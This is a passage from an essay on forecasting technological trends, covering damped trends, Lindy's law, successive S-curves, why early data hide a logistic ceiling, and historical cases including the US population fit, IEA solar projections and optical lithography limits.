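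Damping has a good record on ordinary business and economic data. Gardner and McKenzie tested it on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had used in a forecasting competition. They fitted the model to the earlier part of each series and compared its forecasts with the rest. The damped trend had an average error of 16.2%, against 18.1% for the straight-line trend. The two methods were almost equal one step ahead, at 8.3% and 8.7%, but the gap was wider 18 steps ahead, at 21.7% and 24.8%.

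A later competition, the M3, used 3,003 series. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, says it was the only empirical study in which another method, Theta, beat the damped trend. That result still supports caution about trends, because Theta amounts to using half the slope of a straight line through the data. Gardner helped invent the damped trend, so he is not neutral, but he also quotes a review in which other researchers called it a benchmark "for all others to beat".

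These results apply less clearly to a technology that has improved steadily for years. The 1,001 series were mostly company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. In a subset of 111, most of the yearly series had strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie estimated φ from the data and got a value below 1 for only about 20% of those yearly series, so damping made little difference to accuracy on them. A rival system that damped every series made some extremely large errors, with forecasts well below the strong trends. Gardner accepts that his method may forecast too little growth for such series.

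Past technology forecasts provide some evidence for expecting saturation. In *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Gardner reports that Schnaars found most business forecasts had been too high, with the largest errors coming from assuming accelerating growth. His advice was to "cut or damp any trend estimates". But a market forecast can fail because customers stay away, even if the technology improves as expected, so his review is stronger evidence for damping forecasts of sales than forecasts of performance.

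### Forecasting a slowdown without a date

The main objection to expecting saturation is that none of these arguments establishes when the slowdown will come. Someone who predicts a slowdown every year will eventually be right, but may be badly wrong for decades before that.

Pritchett and Summers expect rapid growth to slow mainly "because that is what rapid growth does", and they are much more confident that it will slow than about why, how or when. They can forecast slower growth without knowing the date. If a trend could end in any of the next twenty years, a forecaster can average over the possible end dates, and the average growth rate will be lower than today's from the first year on.

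Damping can be understood as an average of this kind. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of stopping completely each year. Next year's growth then has a 90% chance of happening, the following year's 81%, and so on, which gives exactly the damped forecast with φ at 0.9. The forecast bends smoothly even though the trend stops abruptly in every possible future. Gardner gives a similar interpretation, in which a φ of 0.9 means that a trend lasts nine periods on average before its slope changes. Abrupt slowdowns are therefore no objection to damping. Pritchett and Summers found, for example, that declines in national growth are more likely to be sudden and large than gradual and small.

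Lindy's law also leads to a damped forecast if growth stops when the trend ends. The table shows the expected further growth of a seven-year-old trend in multiples of the last year's step. This is calculated by adding up the trend's chances of surviving each further year.

| Years ahead | Undamped trend | Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | Lindy's law, trend seven years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
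| 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| No end date | Unlimited | 9 | Unlimited |

Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander offers as a rule against predicting a slowdown too early, gives almost the same expected growth as a damped trend for the first ten years. The two forecasts diverge later because the yearly risk that the trend will end keeps falling under Lindy's law but stays constant with a fixed damping parameter φ.

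A forecaster who shrinks the growth rate doesn't have to choose a date but still has to choose φ, and a short record may not be enough to tell plausible values apart. Growth over the next two years is 1.7 steps if φ is 0.9 and 1.9 steps if φ is 0.95. Over the long run, total growth is limited to nine steps if φ is 0.9 and 19 if it is 0.95.

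## When one method levels off and another replaces it

A third position is that a trend combines the progress of successive methods, whereas Lindy's law and damping both treat it as a single thing that either continues or ends. Each method follows its own S-curve up to a ceiling, but overall performance can keep rising as long as engineers find new methods to replace the exhausted ones. Chipmakers kept finding new ways to print finer lines, but airspeed records stopped when no better engine followed the last one.

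Someone who holds this view can agree with the saturation stance that each method levels off and with the extrapolation stance that the overall trend will continue. The remaining question is whether the next method will arrive in time to sustain that trend.

### One record, three futures

Suppose that each method eventually multiplies performance by ten. Measured in powers of ten, its contribution follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1, and the contributions of all the methods add up:

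log₁₀(performance) = Σ 1/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/2.5))

Σ means the sum over all methods, and mᵢ is the year in which method i is halfway through its rise. Each method takes 20 years to go from 2% to 98% of its rise. If engineers launch a new method every 10 years, starting in year 0, the midpoints fall in years 10, 20, 30 and so on. The table compares this with a case where the third method and all later ones come 20 years late, and with one where there is no third method.

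| Year | New method every 10 years | Third method 20 years late | No third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 320 | 96 | 96 |
| 40 | 3,200 | 104 | 100 |
| 50 | 32,000 | 330 | 100 |
| 60 | 320,000 | 3,200 | 100 |

When each new method arrives on time, performance soon stays within about 5% of a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though every method levels off. When new methods arrive late, performance rises by only 9% between years 30 and 40, instead of tenfold. Growth later returns to its old pace, but the technology stays 20 years behind where it would have been. Without a third method, performance stops rising at 100.

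In year 20, performance in the three futures differs by only about 4%. Even in year 40, after a decade of near stagnation, an observer could barely tell from the performance figures whether a third method is late or never coming. They would learn more by finding out whether anyone has launched one.

The line is straight only because the methods overlap. Each method starts when the previous one reaches its midpoint, where growth is fastest. If each method rose two and a half times as quickly but new methods still arrived ten years apart, annual growth would swing between 3% and 78%, and the chart would look like a staircase.

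For the trend to continue, each new method also has to multiply performance by as much as the one it replaces. Suppose the first method multiplies performance by 10, the second by about 3.2, the third by about 1.8, and so on, with each factor the square root of the one before. Performance will then never exceed 100 times its starting level, no matter how many methods arrive or how quickly.

### When engineers decide that a component has matured

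Companies need to know when a method is nearly exhausted so that they can develop its successor in time. Christensen studied how well they judge this in two 1992 papers on the disk drive industry. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, he compared the recording densities (the amount of data per square inch of disk) that manufacturers achieved with particular components, such as the heads that read and write data. The components followed S-curves, but some manufacturers reached much higher densities than others with the same component before its curve flattened. Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

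Believing that a component has matured can also cause it to plateau. Managers who expect little more from a component move their engineers to its successor. The old component then stops improving, which seems to confirm the forecast. A company that followed Foster's advice to move money when returns diminish could easily produce this result. Sood and Tellis (2004) raised the same suspicion about the whole theory in their study of 23 technologies, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*

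One way to find out why an old component stopped improving is to look at companies that kept investing in it. If they stalled too, the limit is probably physical. If they kept improving it, the other companies plateaued because they decided to stop trying.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen turned from the components of disk drives to their architecture, the way the parts fit together, and found that new companies had an advantage over established ones there. The main architectural changes produced smaller drives. These stored less than owners of large computers wanted, so they sold first to makers of smaller machines, then improved until they could serve the older market as well. The usual drawing of one S-curve replacing another is misleading in such cases because it plots both on a single measure of performance, such as storage capacity, on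 which the smaller drives would have looked merely inferior.

### Long waits between steps

Even a single method may not follow a single S-curve. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies in the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They objected that some of the evidence for S-curves rested on circular definitions. If researchers declare a new technology whenever performance jumps, they will never find two S-curves in one technology. Sood and Tellis instead defined a technology by its scientific principle, so that liquid-crystal displays and cathode-ray tubes count as two technologies however their performance changes. They tracked performance on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as pixels per square inch for monitors.

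The results contradicted the single S-curve. Performance tended to stand still for long periods and then improve sharply. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while others never overtook each other. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) gives an example from lighting, where gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years but regained the lead after almost two decades.

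Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. They built a model called Step And Wait, which estimates how much a technology will improve at its next step and how long the wait will be. Their estimates vary enormously:

| Technology | Introduced | Average wait between steps | Average step multiplies performance by |
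|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 1879 | 19.7 years | 1.1 |
| Gas-discharge lamp | 1932 | 14.0 years | 1.3 |
| Optical memory | 1982 | 10.8 years | 3.6 |
| Liquid-crystal display | 1967 | 3.3 years | 1.6 |
| Magnetic memory | 1937 | 1.3 years | 1.4 |
| Fibre optics | 1977 | 1.9 years | 8.9 |

The measurement method probably exaggerates the steps. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, and this record can't rise until a company launches something better, even if its laboratory is making steady progress. But ordinary gaps between product launches are unlikely to explain waits of 14 or 20 years.

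If steps come at random moments, gas-discharge lamps, with an average wait of 14 years between steps, have a 49% chance of going ten years without one, so a flat decade would be unremarkable. For magnetic memory, the chance is about one in 3,000, and ten flat years would be strong evidence that something had changed.

Given these findings, someone who measures the growth rate just after a jump will extrapolate too steeply, and someone who expects saturation may mistake an ordinary wait between jumps for a ceiling. A maker of liquid-crystal displays could have made the second mistake in the late 1990s. According to Sood and colleagues, these displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and won decisively in 2001. Sony had kept investing in cathode-ray tubes.

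Sood and colleagues also compared forecasts by hiding the last five years of each technology's record, fitting several models to the rest and measuring the errors on a logarithmic scale. The median error was equivalent to a factor of about 1.57 for an exponential curve and 1.31 for a logistic. Assuming no change did slightly better than either, at 1.27, and Step And Wait did best, at 1.22. When the models could also use information such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential and the logistic were almost equally accurate.

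Many of the waits between jumps were longer than five years, so a five-year forecast of no change had an unusually good chance of being right. It would do much worse over 30 years. Sood and colleagues also designed the winning model. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to trust any smooth curve to forecast a few years of a technology that improves in jumps.

### Counting the waves in AI

The obvious objection to stacked S-curves is that they can explain any outcome after the fact, because a forecaster can add another curve whenever the data require one. If progress continues, the forecaster can say that a new method replaced the old one. If progress stalls, the forecaster can say that the successor is late, or, if it never resumes, that there was no successor.

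Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the method to AI. Their main series is the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fit a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of progress:

total = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is a starting value, and each wave has its own ceiling aᵢ, midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. This formula adds the levels themselves, whereas the worked example adds the curves in powers of ten. With this formula, each new wave must be many times larger than the last to keep the total growing exponentially.

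Jin and colleagues use an algorithm to find the values that minimise the squared errors, but they take the number of waves from the conventional history of AI, which has three peaks of activity and two troughs. They use three waves for all systems combined and for academic systems alone. For industrial systems they use two, because the first wave took place almost entirely in universities. They compare their model with a single logistic, an exponential and other curves, but not with versions that have more or fewer waves.

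For all systems, the fitted waves have these values:

| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (number of systems) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

Jin and colleagues project that the third wave will reach 97% of its ceiling by 2040, so they forecast that AI will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation emerges. The forecast depends on their judgement that large language models extend the existing wave of deep learning. A forecaster who thought these models had begun a fourth wave would need another curve, and would have very little evidence about its ceiling from a series ending in 2023.

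The three-wave curve explains 99.96% of the past variation in the series, against 94.5% for an exponential. But it has ten adjustable parameters, and Jin and colleagues did not hold back any years to test its forecasts. They also fitted a log-periodic power law, a formula that financial researchers use to describe bubbles, in which growth can accelerate towards a critical date. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the power law did almost as well as the three-wave curve, with 168.9 against 168.6 (lower is better), though its percentage errors were much larger, at 15.4% against 3.4%. Still, both formulas can follow this history closely, and they have very different implications for the future.

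The fitted waves also do not always match identifiable periods in the history of AI. In the fit for industrial systems, the older wave runs from 1950 to 2046 and outlasts the newer one, which ends in 2033. It is hard to see what method the older wave could represent.

Jin and colleagues found similar dates when they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers on a preprint server. This is weak confirmation because both series measure AI activity rather than capability. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year while making each one far more capable.

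Jin and colleagues also expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out. Their account is therefore consistent with either a plateau in 2038 or continued growth.

### Naming the successor in advance

Forecasters can answer the objection by listing the candidate successors in advance, recording how mature each one is, and stating when it should overtake the current method. Suppose the current method has just stopped improving at a score of 100, and the best candidate scores 20 but its score doubles every two years. The candidate should catch up in about 4.6 years. The forecast is then no improvement for four or five years followed by renewed growth, and it fails if the candidate slows down or if seven years pass without a new record.

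Several candidate replacements are safer than one, but less so if they share an obstacle. If three candidates each have an independent 30% chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least one will be ready is 66%. If all three depend on the same missing material, that chance could be as low as 30%.

A list made in advance will also miss some successors, including the unexpected ones Lizka had in mind. Christensen's smaller drives would have been easy to leave out because they performed worse on the measure that mattered to existing customers. Forecasters can allow for this by estimating how many past successors in the same field an informed person would have listed ten years earlier. If only half would have been listed, an empty list is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling.

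An empty list of successors is better evidence about the next few years than about the long run. New methods usually need time to develop. In the worked example, a method raises performance by only about 26% in the five years after its launch, while performance on the long-run trend more than triples over the same period. If the current method is well past its midpoint and nobody can name a working successor, a forecaster should expect at least a temporary slowdown, even if they think a new method will eventually restore the old rate.

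## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A forecaster has to know a method's ceiling to tell whether the method is past its midpoint. Physicists can sometimes calculate the ceiling, but more often forecasters fit a logistic curve to the measurements so far and take whichever ceiling fits best. Until growth has clearly slowed, measurement error may affect that estimate more than the technology's actual limit does.

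### How measurement error hides the bend

Let X be the exponential that a logistic follows at first. The logistic is then

y = X/(1 + X/K)

where K is the ceiling. The logistic's shortfall, the proportion by which it has dropped below the exponential, is X/(X + K). This is 6% when X is a sixteenth of the ceiling, 11% at an eighth, 20% at a quarter, and 50% at the inflection point, where X equals the ceiling.

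A single reading cannot reveal a shortfall smaller than the reading's error. If readings are typically off by 10%, the shortfall reaches that size when X is a ninth of the ceiling, about 3.2 doublings before the inflection point. With errors of 30%, this happens 1.2 doublings before the inflection point, and with errors of a factor of two, it happens only at the inflection point.

Even these figures hold only if the forecaster knows the original exponential. In practice, forecasters have to estimate it from the same readings, and fitting the curve to them hides much of the slowdown. If the invented series has a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic is 11% below the original exponential by year 14. But an exponential fitted to the readings from years 0 to 14 can pass within 4% of every point with a doubling time of 2.04 years instead of 2.

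The table compares the two situations for a forecaster who takes one reading every two years. In the third column, the bend counts as clear once it is twice the size that random errors alone would typically produce. The inflection point comes in year 20.

| Typical error of a reading | Warning if the original exponential is known | Year the bend is clear if it is not | Share of the ceiling reached by then |
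|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 doublings | 18 | 34% |
| 30% | 1.2 doublings | 22 | 67% |
| Factor of two | None | 26 | 89% |

With 10% measurement errors, the forecaster gets one doubling of warning instead of three. With larger errors, they recognise the slowdown only after the inflection point. Taking readings four times as often halves the typical error of the estimate if the readings' errors are independent, but it does not reduce an error they all share, such as one caused by a flawed test. METR's measurements of AI capability have wide error ranges, which is one reason to be cautious about the disputed sigmoid fitted to them.

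### Why the ceiling and the date trade off

Far below the ceiling, the curve is very nearly K·e^(r(t−t₀)), so early data determine the growth rate r and the product K·e^(−rt₀), but not the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection point by one doubling time leaves that product unchanged. If the doubling time is two years, a ceiling of 1,000 with an inflection point in year 20 gives almost the same early curve as a ceiling of 2,000 with one in year 22, or 16,000 with one in year 28.

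*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) plots how well each combination of ceiling and date fits a slightly noisy logistic. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. Later, the good fits formed a long, narrow band. A single best combination stood out only when much more of the curve was visible.

The last few readings strongly affect where a fit lands in that trench. Suppose a forecaster knows the original exponential exactly and works out the ceiling from the year-14 reading alone. In that year, X is 128 and the true level is 113.

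| Error in the year-14 reading | Ceiling it implies |
|---|---|
| 10% too low | 505 |
| 5% too low | 683 |
| None | 1,000 |
| 5% too high | 1,723 |
| 10% too high | 5,029 |
| 13% too high | No ceiling |

An error of 10% in either direction can thus move the estimated ceiling across a tenfold range. High readings distort the estimate more than low ones because they shrink the shortfall towards zero, and the estimate is calculated by dividing by the shortfall.

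Outside information about either the ceiling, K, or the turning point helps to determine the other. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the 2015–2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil and found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. Fixing the turning date in advance also made the estimates converge, and they became more accurate as the assumed date approached the real one. The researchers could narrow down that date without case counts because the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year. For a technology, the outside information can be a calculated physical limit, which fixes K.

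### Fits to simulated data

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true ceiling and can test how much of the curve is needed to estimate it. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a test with a ceiling of 1 and random errors of about 0.05. The fitting software could not find an answer with 16 readings from well before the inflection point, or with readings that ran up to it. With readings up to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With readings up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

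The test is harsh because the errors, at 0.05, are much larger than the curve's earliest values, which are below 0.01. But collecting more early readings is a poor remedy. A commenter on the post tried 10,000 of them and estimated the growth rate at between 0.91 and 1.01 (its true value was 1), but the ceiling and the date remained poorly determined. Crozier, in *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, ran a similar experiment and recovered the correct curve only once the data began to level off.

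Debecker and Modis (1994) report a more encouraging result in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. From about 35,000 fits to simulated data, they derived a rule of thumb. If the readings cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Their result probably looks better than the blog post's because the blog post's error of 0.05 is more than 10% of an early reading.

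The rule is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether the data cover half the range without knowing the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the rule in terms of half of the fitted curve. This version is much less useful because early fits, as Sandberg and colleagues found, tend to place the inflection point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A series that has barely started can therefore seem half complete.

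Modis, who estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to real data, warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he notes this was within the error he expected. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that missed by far more. It predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by the time they wrote, the number of cases was already at least ten times as high.

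### When the curve is not logistic

So far we have assumed that the true curve is a logistic, which makes forecasting look easier than it is. Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic. The LessWrong post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, which Sandberg and colleagues' paper develops, explains why this doesn't help much. In any S-curve, the growth rate at level y is r × H(y), where H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling K. For the logistic, H is 1 − y/K, which begins to fall immediately, but other S-curves have different damping terms.

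The post demonstrates this with five curves that start at the same level with the same slope: the logistic, one with weaker early damping, one with stronger early damping, one with no damping until a sudden onset, and a pure exponential. They are hard to distinguish at the start and end up far apart.

Sandberg and colleagues give an exact example. Let the damping term H equal 1 up to half the ceiling and then fall in a straight line to 0. Growth is perfectly exponential until the inflection point, at half the ceiling. Ceilings of 1,000 and a million therefore produce identical readings up to a level of 500, and even infinitely many perfect readings from that period could not distinguish them. Some real limits work in roughly this way. A company that doubles its electricity use every year may notice no constraint until it needs more than the local grid can supply. Early adoption data can also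 fail to reveal a limit, because a product's first buyers are enthusiasts, and their behaviour may reveal little about the reluctant majority.

The opposite mistake is to infer a ceiling from a real slowdown. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, people enter lockdown at one rate and leave it at another. Strict and weak lockdowns both bend the curve, but infections peak and decline only if the lockdown is strict enough. Under a weaker one, they keep growing exponentially at a slower rate.

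An epidemic model fitted to the number of active COVID-19 cases from March 1 to March 29, 2020 matched the past well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases did peak around April 18, but the government had tightened the lockdown on March 30, so the peak does not show that 26% was too low.

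Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors, and the forecasts still spread widely. The method allowed for random errors anyway, which may explain part of the spread. The uncertainty did not always shrink as they added more days of data.

Turning points are easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could detect three turning points in the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto five to ten days after they happened.

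A technology can also move from one exponential to a slower one, as when the doubling time in Moore's law lengthened from one year to two. Anyone who fitted a logistic to chip data around that time could have mistaken the slowdown for an approaching ceiling, but the slower doubling continued for decades.

### The American population that was supposed to level off

The best-known fitted ceiling that later failed was for the US population. In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, Pearl and Reed (1920) fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen censuses from 1790 to 1910. The definitive version of their curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million. The curve fit the censuses closely, and Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) reported in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* that its first forecasts were good too. They were 1.6% too high for 1920, about 0.3% too low for 1930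 and 3.7% too high for 1940.

According to the census figures in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*, the population then rose from 179.3 million in 1960 to 203.2 million in 1970, so it passed the supposed ceiling in about 1967. By 2000 it had reached 281.4 million, 43% above the ceiling. A logistic fitted to the whole record up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but there is no obvious reason to trust this estimate more than the earlier one.

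Pearl and Reed assumed that the population had a ceiling and used the censuses only to estimate it. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints the conditions they thought any suitable equation must meet, and the first is that the population should approach a fixed upper limit. The censuses were too early to locate that limit reliably, because the fitted curve has its inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census used. This is the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe. By the rule of thumb from the simulations, the fit would have seemed fairly safe, since the 1910 population was 47% of the fitted ceiling and census errors are much smaller than 10%.

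Pearl and Reed wrote that fitting a curve cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the growth, and they made their forecast conditional on there being no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances". The baby boom after the Second World War arguably broke this condition. But the condition makes the ceiling hard to use, because the fit can't be used to estimate how likely such changes are.

### Three ways to misjudge a fit

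Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which process had produced the data. Sandberg and colleagues quote this 1998 warning, which applies to forecasters who choose between an exponential and a logistic by comparing how well they fit, as many do.

Whether a forecaster measures errors on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale can determine which curve fits better. Suppose the true values are 1 and 100. One curve gives 2 and 100, and another gives 1 and 105. On an ordinary scale, the first curve is better, because it misses by 1 and the second misses by 5. On a logarithmic scale, the second curve is better, because it misses by 5% and the first misses by a factor of two. Fitting on an ordinary scale gives the most weight to the largest values, which in a growing series are usually the latest. Castro and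 colleagues fitted logarithms for this reason. Neither scale is always right, since the latest readings also contain most of the information about a ceiling, but a comparison is fair only if it uses the same scale for both curves.

An exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling, so the best logistic always fits the data used for fitting at least as well as the best exponential. If growth is truly exponential, random errors will make the readings bend slightly downwards about half the time, and the logistic will then fit better, with a finite ceiling that does not exist. Statisticians correct for this by penalising each added parameter, in this case the ceiling. Under the most common penalty, the Akaike information criterion, adding a ceiling to a fit of 15 readings is justified only if it reduces the total squared error by at least about an eighth.

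That penalty doesn't help in choosing between S-curves with the same number of parameters. A logistic and a Gompertz curve can fit the same early data about equally well but have very different ceilings. Software usually calculates the error range for a ceiling as if the chosen formula were correct, so the range leaves out this difference.

Finally, a curve's score on the data used to fit it says little about its forecasts. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues fitted a new logistic to all sixteen censuses. Its typical error across them was 0.88 million people, against 1.37 million for the old curve, which had not used the last three counts. The new ceiling was lower, at 184 million. They declined to say which curve would forecast 1950 better, and the one with the worse fit won:

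| Census | Actual population (millions) | Old curve | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |

The usual remedy is a hindcast, which withholds the latest data and then scores the method's forecasts against them. This is much better than scoring the fit itself, but a forecast with the wrong ceiling can still score well on a short hindcast. The 1920 curve, for example, matched the 1930 census almost exactly even though its ceiling was wrong.

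### What a straight line or a fitted ceiling is worth

These problems weaken a common argument on each side. People who extrapolate often point out that progress shows no sign of slowing, and people who expect saturation often cite a fitted ceiling. The invented series can show roughly how much either observation should change a forecast.

Suppose forecasters have eight readings up to year 14, each with a typical error of 10%, and consider a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling equally likely. They test for a slowdown at the conventional 5% level. If the ceiling is real, the test will detect a slowdown only about 14% of the time. Finding no significant slowdown should therefore reduce their probability of a ceiling from 50% to about 47%.

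If they instead fit a logistic and get a finite ceiling, their probability that a ceiling exists should rise to about 59%. They would get such a fit about 72% of the time if there is a ceiling, but also about 50% of the time if there is not. The fit is evidence only that some ceiling exists, and gives little support to the particular fitted value.

The same test is more informative in year 18, when finding no significant slowdown would reduce the probability of that ceiling from 50% to about 21%. But if that ceiling exists, the inflection point would then be only two years away. A forecaster who needs more warning has to look for the limit in evidence other than the curve, such as the physics of the method, the supply of inputs or the history of similar technologies.

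## Five historical cases

Forecasters have often used physics, supply or the market to predict a limit, instead of the curve itself. They predicted it much too early for solar power and for optical lithography, the printing of computer chips with light. Airspeed records and processor clock speeds, however, stopped rising while some people still expected large gains. American oil output peaked about when a geologist had said it might, declined for 38 years, and then rose to new records.

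### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, which projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year over the next few decades. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted these projections against actual additions. According to ScienceAlert, his comparison found that the projections had been too low every year since 2002. On his chart, actual additions climb steeply, while successive projections branch off and stay roughly level. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, reports that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures but hardly changed the trend that followed.

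In early 2016, according to ScienceAlert, the agency projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) a year, and that growth would level out in 2017 and then decline. In the 2018 edition's main scenario, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), annual additions shrank steadily to 90 GW in 2035 before growing again. The scenario therefore started above 90 GW, so the agency had nearly doubled its estimate of annual additions in under three years and still expected the growth to stop.

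According to industry counts, actual additions were roughly 17 GW in 2010, 100 GW in 2018 and 600 GW in 2024. The table shows what several methods would have projected for 2024 from the 2010 and 2018 figures.

| Method | Additions in 2024 |
|---|---|
| IEA's main scenario of 2018 | 90 to 100 GW |
| Growth of 2010–2018, damped with φ = 0.9 a year | 250 GW |
| Growth of 2010–2018 continued | 380 GW |
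| Actual | 600 GW |

Even plain extrapolation gave too low a forecast, because growth sped up. A forecaster who expected growth to slow somewhat, but had no particular reason to expect it to stop, would have come much closer than the agency's scenario.

The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario in those years projected what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced. It did not predict whether they would later do more, so it was not wrong when they did. This is a fair answer to a complaint about any single edition, but it is less convincing when a long run of editions all came out too low. Governments had repeatedly strengthened their support for solar power, so anyone who needed a forecast could have measured the past shortfall and added it to the scenario's figures.

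The defence also doesn't cover the agency's shorter-range work, which does consist of forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the agency had just raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25%. The agency's new forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% above the one it made in May 2020, when it expected the pandemic to hit the industry hard. pv magazine summarises a journal study of all the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that they projected total energy demand largely accurately but largely underestimated renewable energy, especially solar.

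A careful forecaster in 2018 could have doubted that annual additions of solar panels would stop growing. On a logistic curve, annual additions peak when a technology reaches half its ceiling. Solar panels supplied about 2% of the world's electricity in 2018, so a peak that year would imply a ceiling of around 4%. The agency did not expect so low a ceiling, and its scenario had total capacity rising for decades in nearly a straight line. It therefore needed another reason for annual additions to stop growing. But the well-known obstacles to solar power, such as darkness and the difficulty of using so much electricity at midday, become serious only at shares much larger than 2%, and panels were still getting cheaper.

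### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive resist. Smaller features make chips faster and cooler. Machines of the late 1960s printed features 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, and those of the early 1990s printed features well below one micron. During the second half of that period, experts repeatedly announced that the method was about to reach its limit.

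Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, traced how those predictions failed. She had spent eighteen months in the field and interviewed more than a hundred people. The experts had based their limit on a standard formula from optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest image = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the quality of the optics and the resist. In the late 1970s the machines used light with a wavelength of 0.436 microns. Experts took k to be about 1 and believed the numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167, which gives a limit of 2.6 microns. They thought engineers could shorten the wavelength to about 0.24 microns but not much further, which would lower the limit to 1.44 microns.

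The figure of 0.167 looks like a property of lenses, but it partly came from the customers. A larger lens produces a finer image but has a smaller depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus at least three times as large as the smallest image, because wafers are never perfectly flat or perfectly placed. With k at 1, the ratio of depth of focus to smallest image is 0.5 divided by the numerical aperture, whatever the wavelength, so a ratio of at least 3 requires a numerical aperture of no more than 0.167. Chipmakers improved their process control during the 1980s, and the leading ones became able to work with a ratio of about 1, which allowed a numerical aperture of 0.5.

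Two other assumptions failed at about the same time. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to raise their numerical aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses went on sale in 1978, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon soon made lenses far larger than anyone had thought practical. Better resists and production control also reduced k to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table shows the formula's results with these changes.

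| Wavelength (microns) | Numerical aperture | k | Limit (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Companies spent heavily on the supposed successors to optical lithography. Henderson reports that IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in lithography with X-rays, whose wavelengths are far shorter than those of light. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by the time she wrote, they needed to reach 0.1 microns to displace light. According to Fabian Pease, researchers had used electron beams to draw lines finer than 0.1 microns in 1960 and a feature of 0.01 microns three years later. The new machines didn't replace optical ones despite their better resolution, because they were slower or needed masks that were hard to make.

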